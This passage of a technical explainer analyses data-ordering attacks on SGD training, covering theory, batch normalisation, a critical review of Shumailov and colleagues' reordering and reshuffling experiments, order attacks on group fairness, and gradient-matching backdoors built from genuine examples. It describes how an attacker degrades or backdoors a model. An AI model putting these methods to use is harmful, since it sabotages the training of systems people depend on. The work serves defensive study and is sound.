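| Random draws with replacement (standard deviation) | 0.23 | 0.066 |

The sorted result at η = 0.1 is almost five standard deviations from the typical shuffled result. A fair shuffle would produce that exact pattern of targets about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

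With a lower learning rate, earlier examples influence the weight for longer. In general, the sorted epoch ends at −(1−q)², where q = (1−η)⁵⁰ is the share of the old weight that survives half an epoch. With η = 0.01, q is about 0.61 and the weight ends near −0.16. If the sorted epoch is repeated, the error persists, and the weight eventually swings between +0.25 in the middle of each epoch and −0.25 at the end. The lower rate reduces the attack's effect, but it reduces the fluctuations from honest shuffling even more, so the sorted result is now more than eight standard deviations from the mean. A defender who lowers the learning rate therefore reduces the damage and makes what remains easier to distinguish from chance.

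The η² formula explains where the effect of order comes from, but it approximates the size of that effect well only when N times η is small. For the sorted order its double sum is −2,500, so at η = 0.001 it predicts −0.0025, very close to the exact result of −0.0024. At η = 0.01 it predicts −0.25 instead of −0.16, and at η = 0.1 it predicts −25, which is nonsense.

Shumailov and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model with two weights. They fitted a straight line to points scattered around y = 2x + 17, one point at a time, in order of their current error. The two weights oscillated around the right values without reaching them, and raising the learning rate tenfold made one weight swing much more widely. Since a straight line has almost no spare capacity, they concluded that the weakness lies in SGD itself and not in the size of modern networks.

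### Biased gradients

Random sampling protects against this kind of drift because its errors average to zero. In the example above, if θ = 0.3, the gradient is −0.7 for a +1 target and 1.3 for a −1 target. A random draw picks each target with probability one half, so the average gradient is 0.3, which is the gradient of the average loss. An adversary who picks the batch can shift this average to E[g] = ∇L̂(θ) + b, where g is the batch gradient, ∇L̂(θ) is the true gradient and b is a bias the adversary chooses.

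To see what b does to training, let M be the greatest curvature the loss has anywhere. One update then satisfies

L̂(θₖ₊₁) ≤ L̂(θₖ) − η∇L̂(θₖ)·g + (M/2)η²‖g‖²

Averaging this over the choice of batch, adding it up over t updates and rearranging gives the bound that Shumailov and colleagues use:

min E‖∇L̂(θₖ)‖² ≤ (L̂(θ₁) − L̂\*)/(ηt) + (Mη/2)·E‖g‖² − E[∇L̂·b]

Here L̂\* is the lowest loss the model could reach. The left side is the smallest squared gradient during training, and when it is near zero, the weights have come close to a point where the loss is flat. Longer training shrinks the first term on the right, and a smaller learning rate shrinks the second. The third is zero under honest sampling. If b points against the true gradient, ∇L̂·b is negative and the third term becomes positive, and neither longer training nor a smaller learning rate removes it in any obvious way.

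This is a bound on how badly training can go, so raising it removes the old guarantee but doesn't prove that training fails.

An attacker who must use every example once per epoch is also more restricted than the formula suggests. At any fixed weights, the biases of all the batches in an epoch add up to zero, since together the batches are the whole dataset. The sorted order works because the weights move a long way before the second half of the epoch, so the later biases don't fully cancel the earlier ones. With a small enough learning rate, the weights barely move and the damage fades, as it did between η = 0.1 and η = 0.01.

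This limit does not apply to batch replacement, because the attacker can repeat some examples and leave others out. An attacker who supplied only +1 targets would move the weight to +1 at either learning rate, given enough updates.

Even without tampering, a random shuffle isn't perfectly unbiased within an epoch, because the examples still to come depend on those already used. If 50 of 100 examples have target +1 and 40 of those appear in the first 60, only 10 of the remaining 40 have target +1, so the next gradient is biased in a predictable direction. *How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?* (Safran and Shamir, 2019) treats this dependence as one of the main difficulties in analysing shuffled training. When nobody has tampered with the order, the dependence mostly helps, because later examples tend to correct the earlier ones.

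### How varied the gradients must be

Sorting can do harm only if the gradients differ, and Shumailov and colleagues prove a condition on how much they must differ. They consider a single weight and treat the batch gradients as independent draws from one distribution, with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ. They also assume that the curvature always lies between two positive numbers, m and M.

When the average gradient is positive, ordinary training lowers the weight. The η² term is also positive but enters the update with the opposite sign, so it partly cancels that decrease. The attacker therefore wants the η² term to be large, and can make it large by putting the batches with the largest gradients first, because an early batch's gradient appears in more pairs than a late one's.

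Consider the average over all pairs of (curvature of the later batch) × (gradient of the earlier batch). In a random order the earlier gradient is μ on average, so the expected value is at most Mμ. In the sorted order the earlier gradient is always the larger of the two. On average it equals μ + Kσ, where K is how far the larger of two random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For a normal distribution K is 1/√π, or about 0.56. The sorted order therefore gives at least m(μ + Kσ), and sorting is certain to increase the term if

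m(μ + Kσ) ≥ Mμ, or equivalently σ/μ ≥ (M/m − 1)/K

The theorem in the paper has K on the other side, as σ/μ ≥ K(M/m − 1), but the proof gives the version above, and the paper's example for normal gradients, σ/μ ≥ √π(M/m − 1), agrees with it. For normal gradients, if the greatest curvature is one and a half times the least, the correct condition requires σ/μ to be at least about 0.89, whereas the misprinted one requires only 0.28.

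The condition explains why moving whole batches has less effect than moving examples between them. Averaging B independent gradients leaves the mean μ unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √B. With the bank's batches of 100, the spread between batches is a tenth of the spread between applications. An attacker limited to batch reordering can exploit only that smaller spread, while batch reshuffling can group similar applications and restore most of the original spread.

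Suppose the hundred examples are split into ten batches of ten, with η = 0.1. If the attacker fills five batches with +1 targets and five with −1 and then sorts the batches, one epoch ends at about −0.17. If the attacker can only sort randomly mixed batches, it ends at about −0.05 on average. In the straight-line experiment, batches of four were enough to damp the oscillations, and the weights reached the right values even though Shumailov and colleagues were still reordering the batches.

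This theory doesn't fully describe a real attack. It covers only one weight and small steps, and it gives only a sufficient condition, so sorting might succeed where the condition fails. The attacks also sort by loss instead of by gradient, because losses take much less computation. A large loss usually means a large gradient, but it doesn't determine the gradient's direction. At θ = 0 all hundred examples have the same loss of ½, so sorting by loss would achieve nothing. When the weight reaches 0.3, the +1 targets have a loss of 0.245 and the −1 targets 0.845, and sorting by loss separates them perfectly. In a network with millions of weights, two examples with equally high losses may have gradients that point in quite different directions.

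### Bad, random and good orders

Researchers in optimisation have studied how to order data to make training faster. Their results cover the whole range of orders, from harmful to helpful, at least for bowl-shaped losses. A loss is strongly convex if its curvature never falls below some positive number. The table shows how fast the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value shrinks for n examples and T epochs, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column uses n = 100 and T = 10.

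| Order | Error shrinks like | n = 100, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order in every epoch, at its worst | 1/T² | 0.01 |
| Random draws with replacement | 1/(nT) | 0.001 |
| New random shuffle in every epoch | 1/(nT²) | 0.0001 |
| Order computed from earlier gradients (GraB) | 1/(n²T²) | 0.000001 |

Safran and Shamir prove the first rate using an order in which half the examples pull the model one way and the other half then pull it back, much like the sorted example above. This rate does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data does not help when the model receives its data in the worst fixed order, though it makes random training more accurate per epoch. The worst fixed order matches random draws only when T reaches n. For the bank's 100,000 applications, taken one at a time, that would require 100,000 epochs.

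The first rate still goes to zero, so if the loss is bowl-shaped and the trainer makes the learning rate small enough for the length of the run, training eventually converges to the minimum even with the worst fixed order. The attack in the hundred-example case leaves a permanent error because the learning rate stays the same no matter how long training continues.

A common shortcut is to shuffle the training examples once and reuse that order in every epoch. For quadratic losses with n examples and T epochs, Safran and Shamir show that the error from this method can in general be no better than 1/(nT²), while reshuffling every epoch can reach 1/(nT)² + 1/(nT³) in the one-dimensional case. With n = 100 and T = 10, the second bound is about nine times smaller. Reshuffling helps because errors from different orders partly cancel, while a single unlucky order repeats its error in every epoch.

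Some orders work better than random ones. *Permutation-Based SGD* (2021) introduces several methods, including FlipFlop, which reverses the order in every other epoch. *GraB* (2022) uses gradients from the previous epoch to choose the next order, so that the running total of each example's deviation from the average gradient stays near zero. *Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD* (Cha, Lee and Yun, 2023) proves that no other way of choosing the order can improve on GraB's dependence on n and T.

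The running total also explains why the order of the hundred examples matters. When all curvatures equal 1, the double sum in the η² term is the sum of the running totals before each step. In the sorted order, the total reaches 50 in absolute value before returning to zero. In a random shuffle it is typically about 5 halfway through, and in strict alternation it never exceeds 1. GraB and an attacker both need recent information about each example, GraB to keep the total small and the attacker to make it large.

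Until recently, the theory barely covered the learning rates people use. The proofs that shuffling beats random draws required the learning rate η to be below roughly 1/(nL), where L is the greatest curvature, which is impractically small for a large dataset. Safran and Shamir had also shown, in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems* (2021), that the advantage may take a long time to appear. According to Cha and colleagues' summary, shuffling cannot beat random draws until the number of epochs is about as large as the ratio of the greatest to the least curvature.

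Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, closed much of this gap. For convex losses with bounded curvature, he proves that a new shuffle in each epoch is never worse than random draws at any learning rate below 2/L, after any number of epochs. For learning rates that stay clear of that limit, the two bounds are, up to constants,

random draws: D²/(ηnT) + ησ\*²

new shuffles: D²/(ηnT) + min{1, ηnL}·ησ\*²

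where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and σ\*² is the variance of the gradients at the best weights. They differ only in the factor min{1, ηnL}. In the hundred-example case L is 1, so ηnL is 10 at the higher learning rate and 1 at the lower one. The advantage of shuffling should thus be negligible at η = 0.1 and start to show around η = 0.01. The earlier table agrees, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.23 at the higher rate and 0.018 and 0.066 at the lower.

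These guarantees are for a truly random shuffle, and the loss of a neural network isn't convex. The theory makes it plausible that an attacker who chooses the order can do great harm, but only experiments on real networks can show how much.

### When the batch changes the loss

Batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers, gives the adversary another way to interfere. For each feature, it subtracts the batch's average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The loss on an application therefore depends on the other members of the batch as well as on the application itself and the weights.

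Suppose one feature is income, and a batch holds three sound applicants who earn $80,000, $90,000 and $100,000. After normalisation, their incomes are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Another batch holds three applicants who went on to default, with incomes of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. Their incomes also become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the network receives identical numbers with opposite labels. If all six had been in the same batch, the sound applicants would have had positive values and the defaulters negative ones.

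Wu, Yun and Sra (2023), in *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization*, work out what this does to a linear classifier. Normalisation makes each feature add up to zero over the batch, so the classifier's scores add up to zero too. In a batch where every label is "approve", raising one applicant's score must therefore lower another's, and the logistic loss is smallest when every score is zero. Wu and colleagues prove that, if the model has enough features for its dataset, the best classifier puts every applicant in a single-class batch exactly on the boundary between the two answers.

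Even an honest shuffle can disrupt training if the trainer keeps it for the whole run. Each way of dividing the data into batches defines its own slightly distorted loss. A single shuffle trains the model on one of these losses, while repeated reshuffling trains it on the average over all possible divisions, where many distortions cancel. Wu and colleagues trained linear networks with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 1,000 epochs. The loss of the deeper networks diverged with a single shuffle but not with a new shuffle in every epoch. In more realistic networks, including a ResNet-18, a single shuffle only slowed the last part of training.

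Cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 did not remove the divergence. Unlike the effect of order alone, which fades as the steps get smaller, this divergence arises because the batches have changed the loss that training minimises. An attacker can exploit this only by controlling the contents of batches, so the effect gives batch reshuffling another advantage over batch reordering.

Sorted batches cause the same difficulty without an attacker. *Batch Renormalization* (2017) describes an image classifier trained on batches of 32, each with two pictures from each of 16 classes, out of 1,000 classes. It reached only 67 percent accuracy, but did better when the test batches were composed the same way, which suggests that it had learned to rely on pairs of pictures from the same class. A modified form of normalisation that depends less on the current batch restored accuracy to the level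 of well-mixed training.

*The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (2019) studied training across several machines that each held different kinds of data. The averages used for normalisation differed between machines by 6 to 61 percent, compared with 1 to 5 percent when the data were well mixed. *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (2021) used single-class batches to trace which class had caused each update. With these batches, normalisation forced apart features that should have been similar. To prevent this, the paper computed the averages from extra "ghost" examples drawn from all classes.

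When two classes are equally common, a batch of ordinary size hardly ever contains only one of them by chance. Wu and colleagues calculate that the probability for a batch of size B is at most 2^(1−B). For a batch of 32, that is less than one in two billion, so even one single-class batch would be strong evidence that the shuffle was broken or rigged. Such a batch is much weaker evidence when the classes are unbalanced. If nine in ten of the bank's applicants were sound, about 3 percent of properly shuffled batches of 32 would contain only sound applicants.

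### How much honest orders differ

Looking for signs of a malicious order requires knowing how much the trained model varies across truly random orders. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists data order among the sources of variation between training runs and calls its impact "surprisingly important".

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured how much the test accuracy of image classifiers varies between training runs, using 4,000 runs for each setting. The initial weights, the order of the data, and small alterations to the training images, such as shifts, all varied randomly from run to run. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 1.33 percentage points after one epoch and 0.45 points after four. It was 0.38 points after four epochs when only the initial weights varied.

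In longer training, any one of the three sources of variation was enough to produce the full amount, so fixing the other two removed almost none of it. This seems to happen because small differences grow as training continues. When the experimenters slightly disturbed a network during training and compared it with an undisturbed copy, earlier disturbances led to more disagreement between the two. A change in the order of the first few batches can act as such a disturbance.

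Language models show the same pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens, five for each condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0072 when only the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. These figures are rough because there were so few runs, but data order matters about as much as the initial weights.

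A developer who sees accuracy fall by half a point therefore can't distinguish an attack from an unlucky shuffle, but a random shuffle almost never causes a fall of ten points. Because accuracy is an average, models with nearly the same accuracy can still differ considerably in their individual answers. In the 2023 image experiments, two runs with different random seeds disagreed on about 8.5 percent of their predictions. If the bank's classifier varied as much, about 8,500 of every 100,000 applicants would get a different decision after retraining, even without tampering.

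## How much damage a chosen order does: the experiments

Shumailov and colleagues were the first to test how much harm an adversary can do to real networks just by choosing the order of the training data. They trained two image classifiers and a text classifier while a simulated attacker reordered the examples before they reached the model, without changing any picture, article or label. Accuracy collapsed in some experiments and barely moved in others, and something other than order probably caused part of the damage.

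### How the attack works

The attacker intercepts data between the disk and the training code. It can't see the model and starts with no knowledge of the dataset, so during the first epoch it passes on each batch in the original random order, keeps a copy, and trains a small surrogate model on it. From the second epoch on, it computes the surrogate's loss on each recorded example, sorts the examples by loss, and sends them to the target model in the new order. The surrogate trains on the same batches as the target, so its losses roughly track the target's losses, which the attacker can't observe.

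A weak surrogate is good enough, because it only has to rank examples from easy to hard. Shumailov and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using LeNet-5 as the surrogate. LeNet-5 is far smaller and cannot reach the same accuracy, but reshuffling with the surrogate did as much damage as reshuffling with the target's real losses.

They tried four orders. For eight examples ranked from 1 (lowest loss) to 8 (highest), the orders are:

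| Order | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| High to low | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 1 8 2 7 3 6 4 5 |
| Oscillating outward | 5 4 6 3 7 2 8 1 |

The idea came partly from curriculum learning, in which researchers arrange examples, often from easy to hard, to help a model learn.

In batch reordering, the attacker ranks whole batches by their loss and leaves their contents alone. In batch reshuffling, it ranks individual examples and cuts the sorted list into new batches. With batches of two, low-to-high reshuffling gives (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and (7,8), so easy examples end up with other easy ones. (One sentence in the paper describes reshuffling as changing the order inside each batch. That alone would do nothing, since the batch gradient is an average.)

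### The headline results

The experiments used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), and one text dataset, AGNews (news articles on four topics). Training lasted 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, 200 on CIFAR-100 and 50 on AGNews. The table gives test accuracy in percent for attacks with frozen batches, in which the attacker replayed the data it had recorded in the first epoch.

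| Attack | Order | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 90.51 | 75.56 | 90.87 |
| Batch reordering | Low to high | 79.07 | 54.04 | 90.35 |
| | High to low | 79.65 | 51.48 | 91.80 |
| | Oscillating inward | 78.18 | 51.78 | 91.10 |
| | Oscillating outward | 78.65 | 53.05 | 90.92 |
| Batch reshuffling | Low to high | 30.09 | 20.48 | 59.28 |
| | High to low | 31.04 | 21.15 | 56.54 |
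| | Oscillating inward | 28.94 | 31.38 | 89.23 |
| | Oscillating outward | 26.13 | 18.00 | 65.85 |

Reordering whole batches lowered accuracy by 10.9 to 12.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 21.5 to 24.1 points on CIFAR-100. On AGNews, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.9. The published table puts some differences in the wrong rows, so these figures are calculated from the accuracies. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results for the four orders differ by at most about three points on each dataset, so chance is unlikely to explain the large losses on the image datasets.

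For image classifiers, the table's reshuffling rows understate the damage. Shumailov and colleagues report each model at the epoch where its test loss was lowest. For reshuffling, that was always the first epoch, when the attacker was still collecting data and had changed nothing. The 26 to 31 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects what the model had learned before the attack began. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers did about as well as random guessing, which is 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on CIFAR-100.

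It is unclear what the table measures for text. If all four AGNews scores come from a first epoch without the attack, the attacker's order can't explain why one is 89 percent and another 57. The training accuracies printed beside the CIFAR-100 scores run from 96 to 99.9 percent. A model could hardly reach that after seeing each picture once, so they probably come from a different epoch than the test scores.

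### What freezing does by itself

Image classifiers normally train with augmentation. Each time a picture comes up, the data loader shifts it a little at random and sometimes flips it left to right, so over 100 epochs the model trains on many slightly different versions. An attacker who replays frozen batches removes this variety, because the model gets the same copy of each picture every time. Frozen reordering therefore changes both the order of the data and the augmentation, and we can't tell from the table alone which change did the harm.

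The training accuracies suggest that the missing variety is the cause. Under frozen reordering on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training pictures rose from 95.5 percent to more than 99 percent while accuracy on new pictures fell, as would happen if the model were memorising a fixed set of pictures.

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the attack with fresh batches, which the data loader draws and alters anew each epoch. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, the four attack orders gave accuracies between 89.4 and 90.3 percent, against 90.5 for honest training. The loss fell from about 11 points to between 0.2 and 1.1. Since all four orders scored below the honest run, reordering may still reduce accuracy slightly, but retraining an honest model can easily move its accuracy by half a point.

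Shumailov and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would be to replay the frozen batches in random order. If accuracy still fell to about 79 percent, the chosen order would not be the cause.

Experiments by other researchers partly fill the gap. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs under several conditions:

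| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| New order each epoch, fresh image changes | 95.70% |
| Same order every epoch, fresh image changes | 95.25% |
| No image changes, settings tuned for this case | 90.07% |
| No image changes, default settings | 84.32% |

Repeating one order lowered accuracy by less than half a point, mainly because of batch normalisation. When Geiping and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with a method that doesn't depend on the batch, the gap fell to 0.1 points. Removing the random image changes lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 11.4 points with no attacker present. The comparison isn't exact, since the training settings differed and a frozen batch holds one randomly altered copy of each picture instead of the original, but the results make it quite believable that freezing caused most of the 11-point loss. The AGNews results fit this explanation, because text has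 no random image changes to freeze and frozen reordering had almost no effect there.

Data loaders usually apply the random changes after reading a file, so an attacker who controls only the disk can't freeze them. The attacker would need to control a later part of the pipeline, such as the code that fetches batches ahead of time. If the company storing the bank's data could only reorder whole batches, the experiments give little reason to think it could do much harm.

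### Moving examples between batches

Reshuffling was still destructive with fresh batches. At batch size 32 on CIFAR-10, the reshuffled models scored between about 11 and 35 percent across the frozen and fresh versions, so losing augmentation can't be the main cause of the damage.

The theory predicts a gap of this kind, because whole batches differ from each other much less than single examples do. Batches of similar examples also disrupt batch normalisation. Shumailov and colleagues didn't run their networks without normalisation, so nobody knows how much of the collapse came from each cause.

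The learning rate probably mattered as well. The CIFAR-10 experiments used Adam, a common variant of SGD, with a learning rate of 0.1, about a hundred times its default. Honest training still reached 90 percent accuracy at that rate, but large steps make order matter more, as the η² term implies. After testing many other settings, the researchers concluded that the attacks work as long as the surrogate learns, doesn't settle into a minimum straight away, and the learning rate is high enough.

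Later theory gives the reshuffling results only limited support. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses training problems in which one set of weights tries to lower a loss while another tries to raise it. As in Safran and Shamir's worst case, the error after K epochs shrinks like 1/K², once

K ≥ 10κ² log K

where κ measures how unevenly curved the loss is. The paper takes this slower rate as a justification for the reshuffling attacks. But even κ = 10, a mild value, puts the threshold at roughly 9,000 epochs, while the experiments lasted at most 200. The theorem also fits an attack that slows training down better than one that leaves a classifier guessing at random.

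### Attacking a single epoch

An attacker may control the pipeline for only part of a run. To test this case, Shumailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the data in random order, except in the tenth epoch, when the attacker chose the order. This reset much of the model's progress. The most harmful order filled each batch with pictures from a single class, which requires only the labels and no surrogate model. The model was still worse than an honestly trained one when training ended 90 epochs later. Low-to-high batch reordering left final accuracy about 3 percent lower.

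That last figure is hard to reconcile with the fresh-batch results, in which reordering all 99 epochs after the first lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points. It implies that one reordered epoch did more harm than 99. This may be partly because the longer experiment's results are for the best epoch of each run, while the 3 percent is for the final epoch. The phrase "batch reordering" may also be imprecise here, since the experiment included low-to-high orders of both batches and single examples. Or the difference could be due to chance. The error bars in the published graph show how accuracy varied from batch to batch, not how much it would vary between runs.

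The single-class result is more convincing, because single-class batches disrupt training even without an attacker. But a trainer watching the accuracy would see it drop in the tenth epoch and could go back to the weights saved after the ninth.

### Larger datasets and language models

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2022) tested extreme orders on a much larger scale in *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle*, although they had no attacker in mind. They wanted to avoid fully shuffling huge files. Databases often store records sorted by label or date, and reading them in that order is much faster than jumping around the disk.

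A ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet pictures sorted by class and never shuffled finished at close to 0 percent accuracy. With about 1,300 pictures per class and batches of 512, most batches held only one or two of the thousand classes. Two text classifiers trained on 650,000 sorted restaurant and business reviews reached about 20 percent, the same as random guessing among five possible ratings. Batch normalisation probably made the ImageNet result worse, but it can't be the only cause, since simple linear classifiers without it also lost accuracy on sorted data. Switching to the Adam optimiser did not solve the problem.

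When Xu and colleagues shuffled the data once and reused that order every epoch, training went about as well as with a new shuffle each time. A fixed order is fairly harmless if it's well mixed, which agrees with the half-point difference found by Geiping and colleagues.

Partial shuffling offered little protection. One common method keeps a window of upcoming examples in memory and picks from it at random. With a window holding 10 percent of the dataset, the review classifiers still reached only about 40 percent. So an attacker may not need to interfere during training. If the trainer reads files in sequence, or shuffles them only within a small window, somebody who can rearrange the stored file could sort it by label beforehand. The damage would be obvious, though. A bank would investigate a loan classifier that was no better than a coin toss, and a sorted file is easy to spot.

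No one seems to have independently replicated the loss-based attacks or published a test of an order-only attack on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In the nearest work on language models, Souly and colleagues varied the order of their poisoned examples, but those examples contained altered text, so the results can't show what order does by itself.

Results from small image classifiers may not carry over to language models. Transformers normally normalise each example separately, so single-class batches wouldn't distort the normalisation. Developers also tend to pretrain language models with about one pass over most of the corpus. Training would be nearly over before an attacker that spent the first epoch recording data could act, so the attacker would instead have to sort the data in advance or hold a large part of it in a buffer. But a single pass also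 leaves no later epochs in which the model could recover from a bad order.

### Making neurons die

Sorting examples by loss is an indirect way to choose an order, because a large loss doesn't show which way an example will push the weights. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for examples that push the weights in one particular direction.

Their target was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common type of artificial neuron. It computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with one input x between 0 and 1 might have z = wx − 0.1. If w = 0.2, the neuron is active whenever x is above 0.5. If an update lowers w to 0.05, z is at most −0.05, so the output is zero for every possible input. The slope of max(0, z) is also zero there, so no training example changes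 w any more. The neuron is then called dead, and it stays that way unless something else changes, such as its inputs from earlier layers. A network that loses enough neurons this way can represent fewer functions and becomes harder to train.

Li and colleagues tried to bring this about with a chosen opening sequence. Their attacker knows the model, its starting weights and the training data. It picks 5,000 candidates from the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, trains a copy of the model on each candidate alone, and adds up the weights in a chosen layer. The example that leaves the lowest sum goes first. The attacker repeats the search for each later place in the sequence, starting every copy from the same initial weights and training it on the examples already chosen, followed by a candidate. The remaining digits follow as usual. Because ReLUs never output negative numbers, lower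 weights in the next layer tend to lower its neurons' weighted sums and bring those neurons closer to dying.

This takes a lot of computation. Choosing 100 examples by following the procedure literally requires about 25 million single-example updates, while five epochs of training use only 300,000 examples.

The attack lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93 to 95.04 percent. The gap narrowed from 1.63 points after the second epoch to 0.89 after the fifth, so the attacked model was still learning. Shorter sequences had uneven effects, lowering final accuracy by 0.54 points with 20 examples but only 0.26 with 50. Each condition was run once, with one random seed, on a single small network. With differences this small, another seed could plausibly change the ranking.

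The proposed mechanism is also unconfirmed. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and did not count dead neurons, so the opening sequence may have slowed learning in some other way. Comparing it with 100 randomly chosen examples placed first would have helped. For now, the experiment is better evidence that an attacker gains little from controlling a short stretch of the order than that such control is a new danger. When Li and colleagues instead added 200 synthetic images, all labeled with the same digit, accuracy in most cases fell to between 86 and 88 percent, even though the trainer shuffled everything. An earlier attack had killed neurons by rearranging the initial weights, which requires a different kind of access.

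### Changing results for one group

A fall in overall accuracy is easy to notice, but an order that made the model less accurate for one group of people while leaving overall accuracy nearly unchanged would be harder to notice. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) showed that this is possible, at least in a small network, in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*.

Their main task was to predict from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly predicts a high income, and the gap in how often it wrongly predicts one. The average of these two gaps is called average odds. Over 50 honest runs, average odds varied far more than overall performance did.

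Most of the variation came from the order of the data. When runs used the same sequence of shuffles but different initial weights, their fairness scores had a correlation of 0.94 across epochs. With the same initial weights but different shuffles, the correlation was 0.04. The model changed its predictions for high-earning women, the smallest group in the data, almost twice as often as for any other group.

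The most recent batches had the most effect on a model's fairness score. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models with different training histories and trained them all further on the same batches. Within about an epoch, the models had nearly the same score.

An adversary can exploit this by choosing how an epoch ends. Suppose the bank's data includes 1,000 applications from one district, 500 from sound applicants and 500 from people who defaulted. The adversary puts 333 of the sound applicants early in the epoch and spreads the other 167 through the last part, mixed with all 500 defaulters, a ratio of about one to three. The classifier still trains on every application once, but the applications in its final updates make the district look much riskier than it is.

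Ganesh and colleagues did this with high- and low-earning women, using one high earner for every three low earners near the end of the epoch. A single epoch in this order widened the gap between men and women but left overall performance roughly the same. More extreme ratios widened the gap further but noticeably lowered overall accuracy. Two standard methods for reducing bias did not stop the attack. One gives more weight to under-represented groups, and the other adds a penalty for unequal error rates. The penalty limited the damage because it adjusts during training, but the gap still grew.

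This is stronger evidence than most of the results on accuracy, because it comes from repeating the custom orders on 50 trained models. But the network had only one hidden layer of 64 neurons, so it's an open question whether large models respond as quickly. The attack needs the group labels and control over which examples go into which batch, but it doesn't need a surrogate or loss measurements. It is closer to Goal A, in which the adversary makes the model wrong on a chosen set of inputs. It isn't a backdoor, because it uses no trigger or key.

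The same sensitivity to recent batches limits the attacker. If later batches can replace the effect of earlier ones within an epoch, one honestly shuffled epoch after the attack should remove most of the bias. The attacker would therefore have to control the end of the last epoch to change the loan classifier that the bank uses.

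## Planting a backdoor by selecting genuine examples

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to teach the model a rule about the trigger, and no genuine example shows that rule. Shumailov and colleagues found a way to teach it using only genuine examples. An SGD update is an average of gradients, so if a batch of genuine examples produces nearly the same average as a batch of poisoned ones, it changes the model in nearly the same way. In this method, called gradient matching, the attacker calculates the update that poisoned examples would cause, then searches the real dataset for a batch that causes something close to it.

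### The search

Let X̂ be a batch of poisoned examples, such as images carrying the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. The attacker never sends these to the model. It only computes their gradient at the current weights θₖ and looks for a genuine batch X that achieves

min ‖∇L̂(X̂, θₖ) − ∇L̂(X, θₖ)‖ᵖ, with every example in X taken from the real dataset

Shumailov and colleagues used p = 2, the squared distance between the two gradients. There are about 10¹¹⁵ ways to pick 32 images out of 50,000, too many to check, so they drew 300 candidate batches at random, computed the gradient of each, and kept the batch with the smallest distance. An attacker who can't read the model computes the gradients on a surrogate model. Since gradients change as the weights change, every attack batch needs a new search. With batches of 32, one search computes gradients for 9,600 images, about a fifth of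 an epoch's work.

Up to 30 percent of each attack batch consisted of ordinary random examples, and the rest were selected to imitate the poisoned gradient. Selecting more of the batch improves the imitation but conflicts more with normal learning.

The method has two uses. Batch-order poisoning makes the model give a chosen label to one particular input, without a trigger. Batch-order backdooring plants a trigger that should work on any input.

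Both names are a little misleading, because the attacker selects data as well as ordering it. Shumailov and colleagues describe the attacks as relying "only on changing the order in which genuine data are presented", but this is batch replacement, in which examples can repeat or never appear. An attacker limited to batch reshuffling would also have to train the model on all the rejected examples before the epoch ended, and those would probably undo part of the attack's effect.

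### When selection can work

An attacker who can only select genuine examples cannot plant a trigger that never appears in them. In the data-poisoning attack on the loan classifier, the trigger was a requested amount ending in 13 cents. No genuine application has those cents, so no selection of genuine applications can change the trigger's weight w.

Suppose the trigger is instead a request for exactly $20,000, which some real applicants make. The attacker looks for people who asked for that amount and repaid the loan although the rest of their file scored −3. Their correct label is "approve", so each one raises w by the same amount as a relabelled defaulter did. About 40 such updates bring w past 3. If only five of these people exist, the attacker can show the model each of them eight times and leave out the $20,000 applicants who defaulted. The ordinary weights will also shift, but the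 attacker can use gradient matching to look for batches that keep those side effects small.

Shumailov and colleagues state a more general condition: the covariance matrix of the gradients must be non-singular, meaning that gradients from genuine data must vary at least somewhat in every direction. The 13 cents fail this test. Manoj and Blum showed that directions in which real data never vary are ideal for someone who can insert poisoned examples, but they are useless to someone who can only select genuine ones.

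### Results on images and text

The main experiment used VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Shumailov and colleagues tried two triggers, each affecting 30 percent of the image. One is a flag-like pattern spread over the whole image, and the other is nine white lines that clear the top part. The table gives trigger accuracy in percent, ± the standard deviation across target classes.

| Training | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
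|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Openly poisoned data | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
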